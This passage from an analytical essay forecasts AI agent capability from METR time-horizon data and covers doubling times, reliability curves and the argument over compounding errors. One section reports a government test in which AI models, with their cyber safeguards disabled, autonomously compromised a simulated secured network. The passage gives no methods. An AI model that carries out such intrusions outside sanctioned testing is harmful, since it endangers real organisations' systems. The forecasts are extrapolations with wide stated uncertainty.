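| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
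| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

(In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. The other rows are the January estimates.)

The last row surprised even people close to the work. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought this forecast was much too conservative. But she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite contained few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do, so the data barely constrained the long end of the curve. The upper limit of the interval, 66 hours, was more than twice the length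 of the longest task.

In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. It added no more models to the chart, although companies kept releasing them.

METR resumed the series on 20 November 2026 with a suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, though they did less well on work that calls for judgment. A work week is about 40 hours, the top of Cotra's range.

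A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year. The interval is wide, with ends that correspond to growth of about fivefold and about fiftyfold a year. The new estimate also falls between the two recent ones from version 1.1, which are 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. It is therefore good evidence that fast growth has continued, but it provides little evidence of whether growth has sped up or slowed down.

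### Extending the line from 40 hours to 200

Suppose that the best agents now have a 50% horizon of 40 hours. When would they reach 200 hours, or five work weeks? The horizon has to grow fivefold, which takes $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3, doublings. With a doubling time of $d$ months, the wait is

$$d \times \log_2\frac{200}{40} \approx 2.32\,d$$

At METR's central estimate this is 8.4 months, and at the ends of the interval it is 4.9 and 11.4 months. Counting from the November update, that gives a date around the start of August 2027, with a range from mid-April to early November. Kinniment and colleagues' own naive extrapolation, which assumes the trend continues, gives July 2027. The small difference may come from the starting point, because METR plots each model at its release date and the models in the update were already public. Both dates are about a year before the earliest date Kwa and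 colleagues had projected for a slightly shorter task.

The same calculation can be extended to March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. That is 16 months after the update and allows about 4.4 more doublings at the central estimate, which gives a horizon of about 870 hours, or five months of human work. The slow end of the interval gives a little over two months and the fast end nearly four years. At each of these lengths, the agent would fail half the time. If METR's trend holds, it supports the view that agents will at least sometimes complete month-long software projects by then. It is much weaker evidence about whether they will complete year-long ones.

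Errors in the starting point have a limited effect on forecast dates. Kwa and colleagues argued in 2025 that even if their horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, agents would still be doing tasks of days or weeks in under a decade. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which meant a delay of almost two years at the 2025 pace and means one year at the November 2026 pace. Showing that today's horizons are several times too long therefore moves the optimists' dates by months. To move them by a decade, a critic has to show that the growth rate is wrong or will change.

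### How good the human times are

The data are weakest for long tasks, which are the ones at issue in the debate about planning. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. Replacing those estimates with measurements is hard because it would take so much human time. Timing four people on one 200-hour task would take 800 hours, nearly a third of the human working time in the entire original study, and would yield one data point if everybody succeeded.

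The measured times are also flawed, because METR's averages include only successful attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks in the original study succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong dated 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in several ways to see how much such problems matter. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

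Measurement error affects the slope much less than the level. From GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 40 hours is about 9.4 doublings. If the estimates for the longest tasks were twice the true lengths, the true end point would be 20 hours, with 8.4 doublings in the same period. The average doubling time would then be only about 12% longer. Kwa and colleagues made a related point about their own wide error bars, noting that an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon at once without changing the slope.

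ErnestScribbler found one possible bias that can't be confirmed or ruled out from the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an average professional would need. METR would then have underestimated both the horizons of recent models and how fast horizons have grown.

Another difficulty is that "human time" depends on who the human is. METR's professionals were skilled, but they were new to the code they worked on. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix a small number of issues in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio applied to a 40-hour horizon, someone who knew the project well could do the same work in roughly two to eight hours. The ratio is probably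 smaller for long tasks, because a contractor who spends a week on a piece of code gets to know it. Still, an employer who reads "a work week" as a week of its own experienced staff's time will probably expect too much of the AI. METR makes the same point in its guidance, which compares its tasks to the work of a new hire or a freelancer.

### How much the choice of tasks matters

METR's revision in January 2026 also showed that the slope depends on which tasks are in the suite. For models since 2023, the old tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days and the new ones gave 131. The estimated horizons fell by 35% and 57% for the two versions of GPT-4 that METR re-estimated and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. METR replied that the new estimates mostly lay within the old intervals and that it had probably drawn the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty,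 which it called a natural consequence of updating a suite without rigid rules for what goes in. Part of the apparent speed-up between the two versions therefore came from METR's choice of tasks rather than from the models.

Results differ when the method is applied to other sets of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real software issues, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too low for its easier problems. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applied the method to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, found a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's, but much longer horizons. It put GPT-5 at 14.5 hours, about four times METR's figure, and Opus 4.6 at nearly 38 hours, about three times METR's.

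So "a 40-hour horizon" means little without the name of the suite. The growth is harder to dismiss, since it appears on each of these collections. METR's own tasks are tidier than most real work, so Kwa and colleagues checked whether this explained the trend. They scored the longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of equal length but improved at a similar pace on both. Even the messiest of these tasks had an automatic scorer, so the result doesn't cover work that nobody can score.

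### Whether every doubling is the same size

Extending the line also assumes that a doubling at 40 hours is the same kind of step as a doubling at four minutes. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that works out how hard each question is and how able each student is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their simpler version, the chance $p$ that model $j$ completes a task of human length $t$ is given by

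$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the model's ability and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR in effect assumes that $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let the data choose its shape.

The curve they found is nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's suite was hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. A model whose horizon went from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Their curve also predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, on all twelve scores they computed.

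This could have been bad news for the extrapolation. GPT-4 started inside the flat stretch, and about three of the roughly eight doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 took place there. If those had been easy doublings, one would expect progress to slow once models got past 30 minutes. It didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already beyond the flat stretch in February 2025, with a horizon of an hour, and a year later Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours. That is one doubling every three months or so, on the part of the scale where doublings are supposed to be hard. (Two end points make a noisy estimate, particularly when one of them has an interval as wide as Opus 4.6's.)

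Nguyen and Fithian object to treating equal multiples of human time as equal amounts of progress, but they do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the result, it almost coincided with METR's chart. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do, so nobody can really say that capability is growing exponentially or that it has hit a wall. This is a fair complaint about much loose talk, but it weakens the forecast itself less, because a company with a month-long migration wants to know whether an agent can finish it, which doesn't require a universal scale of capability.

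The reanalysis casts more doubt on forecasts about tasks longer than any METR had then tested. The longest of those took about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle for the relationship between time and difficulty to stay straight beyond that. If a five-week project is mostly more of the same work as a one-week project, the curve could flatten again and horizons would jump. If the longer project needs abilities that the shorter one doesn't, the curve could steepen, and horizons would grow more slowly even if models kept improving at the same rate. METR's November suite is the first to include tasks in this range, and the statisticians' plots would be a good way to check how time relates to difficulty there.

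### An exponential or the start of a plateau

Growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for a long time. The standard example is the logistic curve, which here describes the horizon over calendar time and has nothing to do with the success curve that METR fits for each agent. With a ceiling $K$, the horizon at time $t$ is

$$h(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

and its growth rate at any moment is $r(1 - h/K)$. While $h$ is a small fraction of $K$, this is almost the constant rate $r$ of an exponential.

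A hypothetical example shows how hard it would be to detect a slowdown with the present data. Suppose that horizons started out doubling every 3.6 months but can never exceed 400 hours. By 40 hours, the growth rate has fallen by a tenth and the doubling time has risen to 4.0 months, well within METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9. The horizon then takes 11.4 months to reach 200 hours, instead of the 8.4 it would take with steady doubling, which is also consistent with METR's interval. Two years after the November update, however, the horizon would be only about 370 hours, whereas steady doubling would have brought it to about 4,000 hours, or two years of a person's work.

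METR says it doesn't fit a logistic curve because it has seen no evidence of growth slowing, and because small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings when only the early part of the curve is available. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential, and the exponential fitted much better than either. This is a good defence of METR's description of the past. But with its second reason METR concedes the critics' main point about the future, since a ceiling could still exist even if the data can't show where it is.

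People who expect a slowdown therefore need a reason from outside the chart. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post written after the January update, offers one. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of the computing power that labs buy. A company that spends little on this training can increase that spending many times over without a much larger budget, but once the training takes up a large part of the budget, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lends the argument some support. It found that several measures of capability had clearly accelerated, which seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, the first to get large amounts of this training. It also warned that progress may not have sped up in the same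 way on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

METR's November estimate still puts growth at about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, but the post's window runs to the end of 2027. Other factors could speed growth up, above all the increasing share of AI research that AI systems do. The horizons METR publishes in late 2027 and 2028 will tell us more about which happens than any further analysis of the old ones. Until then, a skeptic who thinks growth must slow has to argue from how AI systems accumulate errors, how they choose between plans, and what they can learn during a job.

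## How much harder dependable success is than occasional success

If METR's trend continues, agents will have a 50% time horizon of 200 hours by about August 2027, and half of their attempts at a five-week project will still fail. That may be tolerable where someone can easily check the result. A company that wants to hand over a project without monitoring it needs to know how long a task an agent can finish 80% or 99% of the time. Estimating this from the 50% horizon requires an assumption about how quickly success rates rise as tasks get shorter, and assumptions that give fairly similar estimates at 80% can give very different ones at 99%.

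### The half-life model

The simplest assumption comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate. For every minute of work that a task would take a person, the agent runs the same small risk of ruining the task, however much of it is already done. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so the same formula applies. If the hazard rate is $r$, the chance of getting through a task of length $t$ is $e^{-rt}$. This equals one half when $t = (\ln 2)/r$, which is the 50% horizon, $T_{50}$. Written in terms of that half-life, the chance of success is

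$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply repeat that to finish a two-day task.

Setting $S(t)$ equal to a required success rate $p$ and solving for $t$ gives the horizon at that rate:

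$$T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

On this model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent that completes a week's work (40 hours) half the time would therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 35 minutes. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% divides the horizon by ten, to about three and a half minutes.

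Ord thought the curve, which has one adjustable number per agent, fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two, though he hadn't run a formal comparison.

### The measured gap between 50% and 80%

The half-life model implies that an agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times as long. Ord considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, whose horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, and reasonably attributed the difference from the model's prediction to noise.

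Noise is a less convincing explanation for a newer model. In a note on its modelling choices that followed the March correction, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes. The measured ratio between the two horizons is about ten, more than three times the predicted ratio.

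Part of that gap comes from METR's method. Its curve assumes almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon rose to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one.

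Errors in the human times also widen the estimated gap between the two horizons. METR roughly adjusted for these errors using several curves, and in the four cases where it could estimate both horizons, the 50% horizon was five to six times as long as the 80% horizon. METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain, but the gap is probably wider than a constant hazard rate would produce and probably much narrower than tenfold.

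### What a falling hazard rate would mean

A wide gap is what one would expect if the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive, which adds a shape parameter $\kappa$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}$$

When $\kappa$ is 1, this is Ord's curve. When $\kappa$ is below 1, the hazard rate falls with time; at 0.6, it drops by about a quarter with each doubling of elapsed time. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for METR's human professionals. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that Hamilton was probably right and dropped his assumption of a constant hazard rate.

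The table applies four curves to an agent that has a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of finishing a 200-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 3% |
| Weibull, $\kappa = 0.6$ | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 16% |
| Weibull, $\kappa = 0.37$ (the human value) | 1.9 hours | 2 seconds | 28% |
| METR's curve, with a fivefold gap between 50% and 80% | 8 hours | 12 minutes | 20% |

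Compared with a constant hazard rate, a falling one raises the chance of success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. If the 50% horizon is one working week, the chance of completing a five-week project rises from one in 32 to one in six. A one-in-six chance is worth taking if attempts are cheap and somebody can recognise a good result, while one in 32 mostly isn't. But the 99% horizon falls from half an hour to two minutes.

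The two-second figure in the human row is less absurd than it looks, because research that METR mentions suggests people fail at 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. A 99% success rate on any long task is very hard for one person to reach when nobody checks their work.

Hamilton takes the low values of $\kappa$ as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work, but the data can't really show this. METR scores only the final result of each attempt, so nobody observed the risk of failure falling during a run. Hamilton inferred the fall by comparing tasks of different lengths, and Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern.

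For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of 5 hours on half of its tasks and 80 hours on the rest, and its hazard rate never changes during a task. At a length of 10 hours, it succeeds on 25% of the first kind and 92% of the second, an average of 58%. If all the tasks shared one constant hazard rate, doubling the length would square that average, giving 34%. The actual average at 20 hours is 45%, because nearly all the successes now come from the easier kind. An analyst who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent's hazard rate falls during a task.

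The human figure has a similar problem, since METR pooled people of different ability. About half of their attempts succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, about 0.4% would succeed at 12-hour tasks, but more than 20% did. People may be better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes, or the stronger professionals may account for most of the successes on long tasks.

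### Half the tasks or half the attempts

In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5 always passed a third of the tasks, always failed a third, and had mixed results on the rest, which suggests that its chance of success varied greatly from task to task. If it had had a 50% chance on every task near its 50% horizon, it would have passed all six of METR's usual runs on only about one task in 64. Most of its failures therefore came from tasks it couldn't do, at least with that scaffold, rather than from bad luck that could strike any task.

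Retrying can make an agent dependable only if it sometimes succeeds at each task. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task can reach 99% by trying seven times, provided that a verifier picks out a success. If it instead always passes half its tasks and always fails the rest, it stays at 50% however often it tries. GPT-5 would have reached about two-thirds, because retrying helps only with the third of tasks on which its results were mixed, and it needed abilities it lacked to do better on tasks of that length.

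For a business with only one type of job, the suite-wide figure of 50% is much too low if that job is among the third that GPT-5 always passed. But six straight passes are weak evidence of high reliability, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will pass six times in a row more often than not.

### How long 99% would lag behind 50%

Optimists can accept all of this and still expect dependable agents fairly soon. If each new generation of models lowers the hazard rate by some factor and leaves the shape of the curve alone, then the horizons at every success rate grow by the same proportion. The 99% horizon follows the 50% horizon at a fixed distance in time:

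$$\text{lag} = d \times \log_2\frac{T_{50}}{T_p}$$

where $d$ is the doubling time.

Decent evidence supports the premise of a fixed ratio between horizons, at least for success rates up to 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. In cybersecurity, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that both horizons were doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months. Hamilton found no link between a model's size and its $\kappa$. Among the curves in METR's note, the one that best predicted results on left-out tasks gave every model the same slope, which implies a fixed ratio between horizons.

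With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon is 1.6 doublings behind the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 6.1 behind. Ord used the seven-month doubling time of 2025 and put the delays at about one year and four years. With the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026, the delays fall to about 6 and 22 months. If $\kappa$ is 0.6, the same doubling time gives delays of about 10 and 37 months.

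For a 200-hour (five-week) software project, which AI would complete half the time in August 2027 if the trend holds, this gives an 80% date between January and May 2028 and a 99% date between June 2029 and August 2030. In March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher, the 99% horizon would be between 45 minutes and 13 hours. Insisting on 99% reliability therefore doesn't by itself justify a date decades away, because a person who trusts the trend should expect dependable five-week projects two or three years after AI first completes them half the time.

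### Why nobody has measured 99%

A skeptic can reply that this calculation extrapolates well beyond the data. Kwa and colleagues said they had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence, and METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many tasks that are almost free of faults and very short. Very short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to get reliable human completion times for them. The result would also be much more sensitive to choices of method. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates, but it bases this on the similarity between the 50% and 80% trends.

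Existing results don't show which curve to use. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's on 14 models, and each fitted seven of them better. Yet according to Ord, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. Hamilton estimates that telling such curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

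Nguyen and Fithian found that success rates were nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Those lengths are close to the 99% horizons that the Weibull and constant-hazard curves give for a 40-hour agent. If success rates barely change over that range, small errors in measuring them could move the 99% horizon from one end to the other.

A model might not have a 99% horizon. If it fails 2% of even the shortest tasks because it sometimes misreads an instruction, it will never reach 99% at any length, and its 50% horizon can keep doubling without changing that. The fixed lag depends on these stray failures becoming rarer at the same pace as failures on hard tasks, and the trends at 50% and 80% don't show whether they do.

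Skeptics can also point out that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, a year apart, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. If that pattern continued, the lag would lengthen with every generation. The comparison is shaky because it spans two versions of the suite, and METR's note suggests that the curve-fitting exaggerates the gap for Opus 4.6. The shortfall may be larger on real work, since Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times the one OpenAI found internally. These objections undermine any particular date for 99% reliability, but they give much less reason to think that reliability has stopped improving.

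### A test that two models passed every time

A December 2026 result shows how dependable an agent can be on one difficult task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

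AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, which is the agent's running time, not a time horizon.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. To establish a rate of at least 99% on this network, AISI would need about 300 runs without a failure, and it would still have learned little about the success rate on other networks.

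The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, is more informative because that model failed every attempt. Under the half-life model, raising the success rate on a fixed task from 10% to 90% takes a half-life 22 times as long, or about 16 months of progress at METR's latest pace. A change from failing every attempt to succeeding every time is easier to explain if the older model lacked some ability that the network required and the newer ones had it. On tasks like that, the time between occasional and dependable success could be much shorter than the half-life model implies.

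## Whether errors must compound

Yann LeCun draws a much stronger conclusion than Ord from nearly the same mathematics. In Ord's half-life model, an agent's hazard rate makes long tasks harder, but a better agent can always have a lower rate. LeCun argues that any system that writes its output one token at a time will almost surely go wrong if the output is long enough, and that better training only delays the failure. If he is right, reliably completing month-long projects will require a different kind of AI model.

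### The argument and its premises

LeCun set out the argument in a 2023 Twitter thread, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. It can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each token has some probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
2. Errors are independent, so the chance of one is the same whatever came before it.
3. No later token can bring the answer back.
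4. An answer of $n$ tokens is therefore correct with probability $P = (1-e)^n$, which falls exponentially as $n$ grows.

If $e$ is 0.01, the chance of a correct answer is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance drops to one half at about 70 tokens for an error rate of 1% and 700 for a rate of 0.1%.

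LeCun granted in the thread that training can make $e$ smaller, but said it cannot eliminate the problem. He repeated the formula in a September 2025 lecture at New York University. In his slides, as PPC Land quotes them, he gave it "assuming independence of errors" and called the decay "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence was a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The formula also assumes that errors are irreversible, which is easier to overlook because the assumption is implicit.

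The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether errors are independent and irreversible. Taken literally as a claim about tokens, the argument fits badly with how models behave, because the formula implies that writing more can only lower the chance of being right. Sinha and colleagues had models look up a list of numbers and add them in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could add at most about six when it answered directly, while DeepSeek-R1, the version that writes out long reasoning first, managed over 100.

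Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues explain the mismatch in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) by arguing that most tokens carry almost no risk of error. They cite studies in which only 5–10% of tokens depended on distant context, while the rest followed from grammar and nearby words. If 90 tokens in 1,000 are consequential, each with a 1% error rate, and the others are safe, the chance of a correct answer is 40%, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 had that error rate. The chance still decays exponentially if the number of consequential tokens grows in proportion to length. Arbuzov and colleagues think the number grows more slowly and may even level off, but this is a hypothesis they haven't fitted to data. It seems doubtful for a project, since the second month of a software migration presumably involves about as many real decisions as the first.

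The argument is therefore more serious if $n$ counts steps, such as commands, edits and decisions, and most of the experiments below test it in that form.

### What a lower error rate buys

Optimists use the same formula in reverse. Sinha and colleagues solve it for the number of steps, $H$, that a model completes without a mistake at a chosen success rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

A system with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing a run of 69 steps. At the same chance of success, an error rate of 0.1% allows 693 steps and 0.01% allows about 6,900, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the run about ten times longer. On a short test, improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point and looks like stagnation.

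Their results for 2025 models show how large these hidden differences can be. They measured the longest list of numbers each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to one uncorrected error in roughly 540, 1,900 and 10,000 steps, and all three models would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps.

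LeCun and the optimists are taking different limits of the same formula. LeCun fixes the error rate and lets tasks get longer without end, so the probability of success approaches zero, while the optimists fix the task and let the error rate fall, so it approaches one. Real projects have a finite length, so in practice success depends on whether error rates fall as fast as the projects people attempt get longer. If success did follow this formula, the 3.6-month doubling time that METR found in November 2026 would mean that the error rate per step was halving every 3.6 months. The formula doesn't determine whether that will continue.

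### Whether one error makes the next more likely

Errors are not independent, and the way they depend on each other at first looks worse for language models than LeCun assumed. In a version of the running-total task with one number per turn, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. They measured how often the model got the hundredth update right, counting an update as right if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Models did worse when the history contained more mistakes. Larger models were more accurate after a long, correct history, but even models with over 200 billion parameters became less accurate when the history was full of errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest it happens because a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue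 an error-ridden record with more errors.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may also have trained them to get the answer right instead of matching what came before. Telling models to recheck their earlier work did not reliably help, because they made new mistakes while checking. Hiding all but the last few turns did help, but only because a running total can be updated from the latest figure alone.

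Self-conditioning has little bearing on LeCun's formula, because $P$ is the chance of a run without any errors, and a model can't be influenced by its own errors before it has made one. It can make recovery harder, since an agent that has made one mistake becomes more likely to make another.

Experiments from 2026 mostly find the same tendency, though few of them use the newest models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed randomly chosen wrong answers in models' context and found that over 75% of the models' subsequent errors repeated one of those answers. The models also became more confident. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), a small coding model scored 6.1 percentage points lower after seeing its own failed program, but no lower after seeing correct solutions to other problems. The drop disappeared at seven billion parameters, the largest size tested.

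Studies that compare short and long tasks have mixed results. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B solved 76% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 33% of tasks four times as long, but it solved 22%. The strongest of the ten models tested, including Kimi K2.5, still solved at least 79% of the longest tasks. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly older models and found that a curve of LeCun's form fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Accuracy per step averaged 58% in the first third of a long run and 44% in the last third, though some of that fall may come from runs that had already gone wrong. Mittal's projections for real work deserve little weight, because they start from an average reliability of 61% per step, which would give a 2% success rate after eight steps, yet they put it at 42%.

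The largest of these tests found much less compounding than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked jobs in simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. The models passed 93% of the jobs individually. At that rate, they would pass 23% of the 20-job chains if failures were independent, but they passed 61%, or 74% excluding chains that no model passed.

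Part of the surplus comes from the test's design. Few of the jobs depended on one another, and a typical successful run through a 20-job chain needed only 14 calls, so some failures did no harm. APIFlow-Bench is therefore weak evidence against compounding in work where every step is critical. It better supports the claim that a workflow can have far fewer critical steps than one would expect from its length, which helps an agent as much as an absence of compounding would.

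The newest models still do worse on long sequences in some tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests them on writing code that simulates a 3D scene through a series of stages. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high as it did on short sequences, and so did Anthropic's Fable 5.1 running in the Claude Code scaffold. GPT-6 Astra deteriorated least in OpenAI's own coding scaffold, so the scaffold around a model affects how quickly its errors build up.

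### Whether errors can be undone

Ordinary generation never changes a token that the model has already produced. Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, treat this as a cause of accumulating errors and propose a method that goes back and replaces recent tokens. But even without replacing tokens, a model can write that its last line was wrong and continue correctly. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and found that every model tested could recover from some of them, although all except DeepSeek-R1 did noticeably worse than without the mistakes. To recover from errors, agents can also rerun a test or restore an old version of a file.

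Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps and repairs some share of those errors before they do damage. Any error it doesn't repair makes the task fail. The table shows its chance of success.

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 20% | 45% | 0.03% | practically 0 |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
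| 90% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If an agent repairs 99% of its errors, its effective error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 per step, and a 1,000-step task that would almost certainly have failed will usually succeed. The chance of success still declines exponentially with the number of steps, and at 10,000 steps it is 37%.

Miranda proposes a model in which the decline can stop altogether. The agent is either on course or off course. At each step it has a probability $e$ of leaving the course and, once off it, a probability $r$ of returning. For an agent that starts on course, the chance of being on course after $n$ steps is

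$$P_n = \frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, this settles at 91%, whether the task has 1,000 steps or a million. The result depends on every error remaining repairable throughout the task. If one error in a hundred does permanent damage, for example by deleting data that has no backup, the exponential decay returns, at a rate of about one fatal error per 10,000 steps. Only errors that nobody repairs in time compound, and their rate can be very different from the rate at which a model makes errors.

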